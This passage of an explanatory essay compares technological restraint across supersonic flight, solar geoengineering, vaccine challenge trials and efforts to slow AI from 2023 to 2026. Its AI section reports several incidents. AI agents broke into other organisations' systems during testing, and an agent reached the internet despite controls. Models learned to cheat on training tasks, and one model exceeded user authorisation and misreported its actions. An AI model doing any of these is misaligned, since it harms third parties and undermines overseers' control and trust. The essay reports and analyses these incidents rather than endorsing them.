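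The FAA had a reason to limit speed rather than noise. In 1973, researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, or monitor or control booms reliably, whereas anyone can read a speed off an instrument. The agency said then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept the special permits partly so that somebody could prove it. But a company would have had to develop the aircraft first and then hope that the agency would change the rule, because nothing obliged the FAA to set a noise limit once the science improved. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had a similar defect, but biologists had many valuable experiments waiting and pressed for changes.

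Research on quieter booms continued despite the ban, mostly at public expense. Some of it aimed to shape aircraft so that their shock waves don't merge. In 2003 NASA and Northrop Grumman tested an F-5E fighter with a remodelled nose, and its boom was about a third weaker. The ban did not end all private interest, and the business-jet maker Gulfstream later worked with NASA on a telescoping nose spike. NASA's current test aircraft, the X-59, has a very long, thin nose to keep its shock waves from merging. It first flew in October 2025, and a warning light cut its second flight short in March 2026, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. By early June it had made fifteen flights and reached Mach 0.95, and Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026) reported that it was likely to pass Mach 1 within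 days. NASA plans to study how people respond to the softer sound, much as the FAA studied responses to sonic booms in Oklahoma City.

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, took a different approach, called Mach cutoff. Its small test aircraft, the XB-1, used it to fly faster than sound in January and February 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the wave turns upwards before it reaches the ground. Sound travels at about 660 miles per hour at cruising height and 760 at ground level, so the limit is about Mach 1.15 in still air under average conditions.

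The technique therefore gives up most of the speed that made supersonic flight attractive. Between New York and Los Angeles, flying at Mach 1.15 would save about 70 minutes compared with a jet cruising at Mach 0.85. Boom claims that Overture, its planned airliner with 65 to 80 seats, would save at least 90 minutes, according to AviationPros' *Supersonic Flight Bill Clears First Committee Step in US House* (2026). Saving that much would require favorable weather or a comparison with a slower jet.

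### Repealing the rule

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline for repeal as 3 December 2025. The agency missed it and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, with comments due by 17 August. Under the proposal, operators would no longer need permission for each route if they could show that their booms would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot on the ground. The booms over Oklahoma City had averaged ten to fifteen times that pressure.

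Congress is moving in the same direction. The House passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by voice vote in March 2026, and a Senate committee sent a matching bill to the floor in July, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate* (2026). The Senate bill's main sponsor said it would help the United States defeat China in the race for the next supersonic aircraft, though a similar appeal to national leadership had failed to save the SST.

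| Rule | What it limits | Which supersonic flights it allows over land |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rule of 1973 | Speed | None without a special permit, however quiet |
| FAA proposal of 2026 | Pressure on the ground | Those whose booms stay within 0.11 psf |
| House bill of 2026 | Booms reaching the ground | Those with no boom on the ground |

The FAA's proposal is closer to a rule on harm, but it still uses pressure as a proxy for what bothers people. Aerospace America notes that the agency chose neither a decibel level nor a measure of annoyance. According to NASA's history, the noise people hear comes mainly from how abruptly the pressure changes. An aircraft shaped to soften its boom might therefore exceed 0.11 psf and still be fairly quiet, but the proposal would prohibit it. The FAA says there is not yet enough data to set a tolerable level for audible booms, and the United Nations' aviation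 agency does not expect to finish a standard for them until 2031.

Even a final version of this rule would not, on its own, bring supersonic passenger flights to America. The FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and the executive order gives it until June 2027 to complete the standards. Boom finished a factory in North Carolina in June 2024 but has hired few people there while it works on an engine. It plans to charge about $200 million for each Overture, and airlines will have to decide whether enough passengers would pay extra to arrive an hour or so earlier.

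## Solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials

The American speed limit kept supersonic airliners off land routes but let engineers keep studying quieter sonic booms. In the other two cases that AI Impacts investigated, research itself was restrained. Scientists and campaigners discouraged solar geoengineering experiments, and ethical rules slowed vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. As a result, people never gained some of the knowledge needed to justify using either technique.

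### How particles could cool the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to offset global warming. The most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed fine droplets that reflected sunlight. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, estimate that this cooled the planet by roughly 0.5°C for about two years. Specialised aircraft could release sulphur dioxide or another reflective material at an altitude of about 20 kilometres.

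The height matters because particles last much longer in the stratosphere. Pollution from fossil fuels also reflects sunlight, but it falls out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Stratospheric particles typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026). Aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as people wanted the cooling.

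The method leaves carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying. If the flights stopped suddenly, the particles would soon disappear and the warming they had masked would return quickly, an effect scientists call termination shock. In June 2026, four prominent climate scientists warned that a programme might have to continue for a century or more to avoid this, according to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026).

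### Costs and benefits

AI Impacts estimates that stratospheric aerosol injection would have direct costs of $1–10 billion a year. By mid-century, it could bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by preventing most of the damage AI Impacts expects from climate change. Indirect costs, mainly from reduced solar power output and perhaps slower crop growth, might add up to $100 billion a year.

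The estimate of direct costs holds up fairly well. Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes a study that put the cost of a programme to halve the growth in the warming effect of human emissions at a little over $2 billion a year for the first 15 years. The Debrief, a science news site, gives a theoretical figure of $10 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Wake Smith, who co-wrote the first study, has estimated that a scheme to cool only the poles would need about $15 billion at the start for airports, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). The four climate scientists object to the expense, but a century at $10 billion a year comes to $1 trillion, no more than the low end of AI Impacts' range for a single year's benefit.

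The benefits are much less certain. Since 2011 several modelling groups have run the same geoengineering scenarios and compared results. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, they found that injection could hold temperatures steady while carbon dioxide rose, but that average rainfall would then decline. Dakota Gruener, who runs a research group called Reflective, told Roberts that estimates of basic aerosol physics differ by a factor of two. The Debrief reports that researchers at Columbia University concluded the outcome would depend as much on governance as on physics, because countries acting separately would have much less control over it.

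If the potential benefit is $1 trillion a year and injection delivers half of it, the world gains $390 billion a year after $100 billion in indirect costs and $10 billion in direct costs. Errors in the price of aircraft hardly matter at that scale, but a one-in-ten chance of $4 trillion a year in unexpected damage would cancel the gain. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. It may be right, but the research that was supposed to provide evidence that could settle this is missing.

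### The taboo and the cancelled experiments

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed the method in 1974. For the next three decades researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering, and AI Impacts describes a taboo on the subject. Many climate scientists feared that a cheap technical fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued in an essay that the idea deserved research because efforts to cut emissions were failing. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

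AI Impacts concludes that a single eminent scientist, Crutzen, broke the taboo on solar geoengineering research. The timing fits, but climate change was attracting far more attention in those years anyway, and Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that the field stayed on the fringes for years after Crutzen's essay. Much of the new work was computer modelling, which hardly anyone could obstruct.

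Outdoor experiments needed permission, and AI Impacts counts two attempts after 2010, both of which failed. The first was SPICE, a British project that planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon. Campaigners objected, and the researchers called the test off in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

The second was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The team wanted to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Their first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would only have tested the equipment and released no dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups protested. The project's own advisory committee recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended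 the project in March 2024.

Two kilograms of dust would have endangered nobody. The opponents worried about what the research might lead to, and stopping it early was an effective way to prevent that. Large countries seem unwilling to cool the planet without outdoor experiments to measure the effects and risks. Funding agencies listen to climate scientists, most of whom oppose the idea, and rarely pay for such experiments. AI Impacts points out that opponents argue nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that the evidence is missing because people have opposed even small experiments.

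Allowing SCoPEx would not have broken this cycle by itself. A small release can show how particles clump together and react with ozone, but researchers would need something close to actual use to learn what a full programme would do to the Indian monsoon. AI Impacts is also not surprised that nobody has used the technology yet, since it acts within months or years and the damage from warming is not yet very severe. Geoengineering is therefore a good example of restraint on experiments, but weak evidence about restraint on deployment.

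### Start-ups, British funding and state bans

By late 2026, restraint on research was weakening in some places and strengthening in others. Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022. MIT Technology Review reported that he had not asked anyone's permission. He then co-founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for similar launches. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, within weeks of the first press reports.

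Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is much better funded. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and ways to disperse and monitor them, and it hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The company planned to begin outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher at Cornell University, thought the company was moving far too quickly. Opposition has stopped university researchers, who sought approval and published their plans, more effectively than it has stopped entrepreneurs. Scott Alexander feared that pressure on AI would likewise slow the most careful builders first.

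Public funding has also begun. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of which included small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would carry mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back without releasing any. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the summit with the mood a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers signed an appeal to end public funding for the field.

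Scientists remain divided over solar geoengineering. In *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, Kaufman (2025) reported that more than 40 experts had judged geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and probably dangerous, while more than 120 others called research "urgently needed". Members of the UN's biodiversity convention, which the United States has never joined, agreed in 2010 to avoid large-scale geoengineering but exempted small scientific studies.

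American states have moved the other way. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Breaking Florida's law is a felony that carries a fine of up to $100,000. Some supporters believe that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals, a conspiracy theory that about a tenth of Americans accept. Nobody in Florida had been doing what the law banned, so the state has recorded no violations and gave up very little. But some of the bills are so broad that they could in theory cover a student running a climate model. In Alaska, people have begun to favour permits over a ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

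State laws have little effect on whether anyone eventually cools the planet. A 2025 study by Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith, summarised in the Salata Institute's *New paper*, considered who could lower global temperatures by 1°C by mid-century. This would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which limits it to about ten countries. Only the United States and China could go ahead despite strong opposition from other countries. If so, restraint depends mostly on two governments, which makes it easier to arrange than a rule that everyone has to follow. But the two are rivals, and *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

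### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers wait for participants to catch it naturally. Pfizer enrolled about 43,000 people in its covid trial and waited until 170 had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If exposure infected half of unprotected people and the vaccine worked as well as Pfizer's did, a challenge trial with 50 volunteers in each group would produce about 25 infections in the placebo group and one or two in the vaccine group.

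The exposure can take as little as two months, but the preparation is slow. Researchers have to grow the germ to pharmaceutical standards, find a dose that makes people only mildly ill, and set up isolation wards. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) says this takes at least eight months and usually 12 to 18. Volunteers are normally young and healthy, so the results may not apply to older people, and a small trial will miss rare side effects.

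Challenge trials are as old as vaccination. In 1796 Edward Jenner gave an eight-year-old boy cowpox and then exposed him to smallpox. Some later researchers treated their subjects much worse. At the Willowbrook School in New York, doctors infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis between the 1950s and 1971. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated. Public anger over these and other scandals led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions to have boards that review research on people before it starts.

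Challenge trials continued under this system. AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and does not consider them a technology that anyone has fully resisted. A challenge trial helped the University of Maryland develop a cholera vaccine that American regulators approved in 2016. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that about 30 challenge trials now begin each year, or 2 per cent of trials for infectious diseases. The share is low partly for ethical reasons, but also because many diseases are too dangerous, too slow or too hard to treat to give to volunteers.

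### Blame for approving, none for refusing

Review boards face the same lopsided blame as nuclear regulators, a pattern AI Impacts calls asymmetric justice. Researchers and their institution get the prestige for an important discovery, but if a volunteer dies or the public decides the study was unethical, the board shares the disgrace. If the board blocks a trial that would have saved thousands of lives, nobody can name the people who died as a result, so nobody blames it. A board that cares about its reputation therefore has an incentive to refuse a trial or demand more paperwork, however large the benefit might be.

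The rules of American review boards make the problem worse. Boards don't have to justify their decisions, and researchers cannot appeal them. Federal auditors check that boards have documented everything, which rewards thoroughness rather than speed. But the 1974 law was meant to make boards cautious about approving research, since the researchers at Willowbrook had plenty of incentive to go ahead and the children had no way to refuse.

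The covid case is weak evidence that boards caused the delay. AI Impacts names no board that turned down a covid challenge trial, and a British ethics committee approved one in February 2021. Most drug companies never asked to run one, perhaps because they expected a refusal. If so, the boards restrained them without leaving a record.

### What earlier covid vaccines would have been worth

AI Impacts estimates how much the United States would have gained if challenge trials had made vaccines available two months earlier, or six months earlier under a more drastic plan. One method spreads the total cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months and counts the cost of the months saved as the gain. The other compares deaths in the years before and after vaccines became available.

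| Method | Two months earlier | Six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pandemic's total cost | $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives | $2.4–5.3 trillion and 260,000–340,000 lives |
| Deaths before and after vaccines | 20,000 lives | 60,000 lives |

To get global figures, AI Impacts multiplies the monetary figure by four and the deaths by six. It considers both methods' results underestimates, but the first method assumes that each month of earlier vaccination would have removed a whole month of the pandemic, although people kept dying in large numbers after vaccines arrived. That assumption is probably the main reason for the fivefold gap between the two rows.

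The two-month figure is also doubtful. It depends on researchers having finished preparing by July 2020, six months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but AI Impacts itself puts the minimum preparation time at eight months. Even a quick result might not have helped much, because the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had those data. Proof of effectiveness in September would have sped up authorisation only if the FDA had accepted less evidence of safety.

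Under the six-month plan, researchers would have skipped the preparation in March 2020 and exposed volunteers directly to people sick with covid. AI Impacts calls this very speculative. It also notes that factories might not have been ready and the public might have distrusted a rushed vaccine.

There is still a strong case that society was too cautious with people who wanted to help. The campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who said they would take part in a challenge trial. The risk of death from covid for someone in their twenties was about 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of deaths among 100 volunteers of that age was 0.01. Getting a vaccine even one week sooner would have far outweighed that risk.

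British researchers ran at least two covid challenge trials, though AI Impacts counts one. From March 2021, a team led by Imperial College London gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 30. About half became infected and none fell seriously ill. An Oxford team then exposed people who had already had covid. Both teams studied infection and immunity, and by then regulators had authorised several vaccines. The work at least provided a tested method. If scientists had run more such trials before 2020, they might have prepared faster, although AI Impacts is unsure how much the shortage of past trials mattered.

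### Strep A vaccines

Katja Grace's example of strep A concerns ordinary vaccine trials, not deliberate infection, but it shows more clearly how a restriction can discourage the research that might justify lifting it. In 1969 American researchers reported that three of 21 children given an experimental vaccine developed rheumatic fever, the complication the vaccine was supposed to prevent. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A material in bacterial vaccines. Better-purified vaccines might have avoided the problem, but researchers had little reason to develop and test products they could not sell. The agency repealed the rule in 2005.

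Grace describes this as a ban on human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. That is roughly right in effect, but the rule restricted what vaccines could contain, and a small American trial began in 1999. The rule is also not to blame for most of the 500,000 deaths a year she mentions. There is still no licensed strep A vaccine two decades after the rule's repeal. The bacterium has many strains, and most of the people it kills live in poor countries that could not pay much for a vaccine.

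### Who would have gained

AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is that the value may not have gone to anyone who could act. This doubt is especially serious for solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

No single actor would receive the trillions of dollars in benefits from geoengineering. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same price or less. The largest oil companies, which make $10–25 billion a year in profit, might want to protect their market, but they would have to spend much of that profit on geoengineering and would face a public backlash. AI Impacts thinks a large country could gain about $10 billion a year after costs, which is at most a hundredth of the global benefit. This estimate may be too low, because it is based on what governments say their present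 climate policies are worth. A country that would otherwise suffer a tenth of the world's climate damage could gain $100 billion or more, but it would also get the blame for any drought or flood that followed. A government that holds back to avoid blame is partly protecting itself, and AI Impacts doesn't count that as resisting a temptation.

AI Impacts' case study says that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions more from covid vaccines by starting two months earlier, but its later summary doubts this because demand was not changing that quickly. The doubt seems justified, since governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance and the companies were selling all they could make. Earlier approval would mostly have brought the same payments forward. A company that beat its rivals by two months might have won extra orders, but a death in a challenge trial could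 have cost it much more.

The clearest temptation was political, because President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election. His administration had spent billions of dollars to speed up development and production. The FDA, an independent regulator, resisted his pressure to have a vaccine approved by election day, and so did Pfizer. The dispute was over how much safety evidence to require and had nothing to do with challenge trials.

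## Attempts to slow AI itself, 2023 to 2026

No American agency has to approve an AI model before a company trains or releases it, whereas the FDA had to authorize Pfizer's covid vaccine before the company could sell it. People who wanted to slow AI therefore had to persuade the companies, or get a government to refuse them something they needed. They achieved almost nothing until 2026, when two of the leading companies paused some of their work for a few weeks and several American states moved to delay new data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI.

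### Two open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

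No major developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. No company released a clearly better model than GPT-4 within the six months, but that doesn't show the letter worked, because Google was training its Gemini models during that time and released them in December.

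The institute made its second attempt in October 2025, with a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no fixed end date and would not apply to existing AI. It would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement had no visible effect on the companies either. Violations of such a ban would also be hard to identify, because there is no agreed test for whether a training run counts as developing superintelligence.

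### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the leading AI company Anthropic had already promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. As far as is publicly known, the company never had to act on this promise.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause dangerous AI development in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped the explicit references to pausing, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and instead promised safeguards, published evaluations and regular updates on risk. Anthropic's reason was that if only careful developers stop, the least careful set the pace, which is the arms-race objection Scott Alexander raised in 2022.

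The promise was always weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could revise the policy at any time and had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Still, the promise's removal is evidence that competition weakens voluntary restraint, because the company had publicly tied its reputation to keeping it.

Anthropic still showed some restraint. In April it said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. For roughly a month it froze changes to the tasks it used in training, after finding that models were learning to cheat on some of them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of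 these tasks as faulty and restored them only after fixing them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that cared only about its products might have done the same, because learning to cheat makes a model a worse product.

### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. In September an OpenAI agent reached the internet during training, although the company had tried to prevent it. Both companies responded by stopping some work, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

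| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted; some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Most training resumed; some tasks awaited manual review or new monitoring |
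| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed, except for the model involved in the incident |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date when announced in late September | Earlier models stayed on sale |

The August pause was narrower than many headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* specifies that it did not cover all research, training or customer products. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The new monitoring continues to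 add about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, by weeks. On 7 August it said that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI nevertheless decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough for release and began the rollout two days later, keeping the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

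The September pause was wider but shorter. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's decision to halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks outsiders had not known whether the pause was still on. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had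 not verified this.

In a separate decision, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had been trying to make the model more persistent on difficult tasks, and had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

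### Why the companies held back

None of these pauses fits AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation very well, because much of the harm would have fallen on the companies themselves. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Business customers have good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so another break-in would have come at a bad time.

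Keeping staff was another consideration. Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also considered the company's effort legitimate.

Even so, the pauses count against the view that a company in a race can never stop. OpenAI halted valuable training without any agreement that its rivals would do the same, and Anthropic paused some of its own training six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. But the companies gave up only a few weeks, while they had a specific fault to repair. They have not yet shown that they would stop for months over a danger they could not fix quickly.

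There is also no clear rule now for when the companies would slow or stop development. OpenAI says that if going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" development, but the company decides what counts as unacceptable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) includes his comments and compares the two companies' responses.

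### Calls for coordinated pacing

Adler's demand was similar to what many people inside the companies were already asking for. After the July incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

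The 2023 letter had come mostly from people outside the leading companies and demanded an immediate halt. This one had the support of people who could order a halt, but it asked only for the means to slow down later, which made it much easier to sign. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and government to coordinate. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field as soon as possible. Such a mechanism would address the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise, since its rivals would have to slow down too.

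On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Musk also agreed with Amodei, but Trump dismissed the fears about AI.

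The investment manager Invesco doubted that much would change. It observed that Anthropic still planned to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure, and thought any pause might last only a few weeks. Investors in AI have a reason to hope so, but the spending plans are good evidence for Invesco's view, because a company that expected to train much less over the next few years would presumably try to cut its orders for computing power. The plans don't prove that the calls for a slowdown were insincere, since Amodei was proposing a coordinated one, which did not yet exist.

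On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The reported terms don't limit training or release, so the accord might make the companies more careful but would not by itself slow them.

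### Data centres

The firmest restrictions were on data centres, and they came from people who were mostly worried about things other than AI itself. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and needs land, permits and often a lot of water, so local and state governments have several ways to stop one. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that towns or counties in at least fourteen states had adopted moratoriums by December 2025. More than 200 groups and Senator Bernie Sanders were calling for a national one.

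In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had previously welcomed data centres, paused new projects until the state completed an audit. He said developers must show how they would pay their own way, supply their own power and water, and avoid disrupting neighbourhoods. Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's governor also began requiring local approval for new projects, and Arizona's governor suspended new tax breaks for three years. Trump argued that states would lose jobs and tax revenue.

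Abbott's pause covered state permits and new connections to the grid, and he expanded it in September. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had suggested halting all new data centres until Texas passed laws to protect residents. Democrats who had promised pauses also won in Ohio and Georgia. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause. Those states had 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41 per cent of the national total. Texas had 88.4 gigawatts of this, and Texas, Ohio and Georgia together had more than four-fifths.

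Other reports support the general picture. The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) cites a separate tracker's finding that 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor favoured bans or moratoriums. That count is presumably higher because favouring a moratorium is a weaker commitment than promising one. The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) uses Cleanview's data, so it is not an independent check on the 41 per cent figure. A column in The Indian Express exaggerated by describing that share of the pipeline as already stalled.

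Most of these pauses are still promises, and the governors say they intend to let building resume once new rules are in place. Republicans in the Texas Senate and in both chambers of Ohio's legislature will have a say in those rules. The pledges concern new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts that developers are already building across the country are less at risk. The figure for planned capacity also overstates what would be built, because developers often ask for power in several places at once. Developers who meet resistance may go abroad or to Florida, Oklahoma or Alabama, where candidates who favoured a moratorium lost.

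Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and by Cleanview's count the side that wanted limits won at least 36 of them. The affected projects total less than 2 gigawatts, about half a per cent of the national pipeline. The votes may have a larger effect on officials elsewhere. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta was planning a campus, voters recalled the mayor and two other commissioners.

Voters who oppose data centres usually talk about electricity bills and water, not superintelligence. A state that keeps data centres out to protect its residents resembles the European governments that kept GM crops out of their fields. It gives up tax revenue and jobs, but it is not resisting a temptation in AI Impacts' sense. As with GM crops, a local ban moves some of the activity elsewhere, and people in Texas can still use an AI system trained in Malaysia.

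### Slowing that nobody chose

AI companies also face limits unrelated to caution. They wait years for grid connections, and some build their own gas plants to avoid the queue. They can buy only as many advanced chips as manufacturers produce. American export controls, in force since October 2022, deliberately restrict chip sales, but their aim is to hold back China, not AI in general.

Money may become another limit. In autumn 2026 the economist Paul Krugman noted that shares in the companies building the largest data centres had dropped 27 per cent from their peak, and that insuring AI companies' bonds against default had become much more expensive. Krugman attributes the nervousness to doubts about whether these companies can earn back what they spend. Fear of regulation could have added to it, but he offers no way to separate the two. The column in The Indian Express expresses the hope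 that a crash would serve as a pause, giving legislatures and courts time to catch up. It might, since earlier collapses in AI funding slowed the field, but the delay would be accidental, like the one caused by the neglect of penicillin. Krugman also thinks a burst bubble would almost surely cause a recession.

### Whether AI progress has slowed

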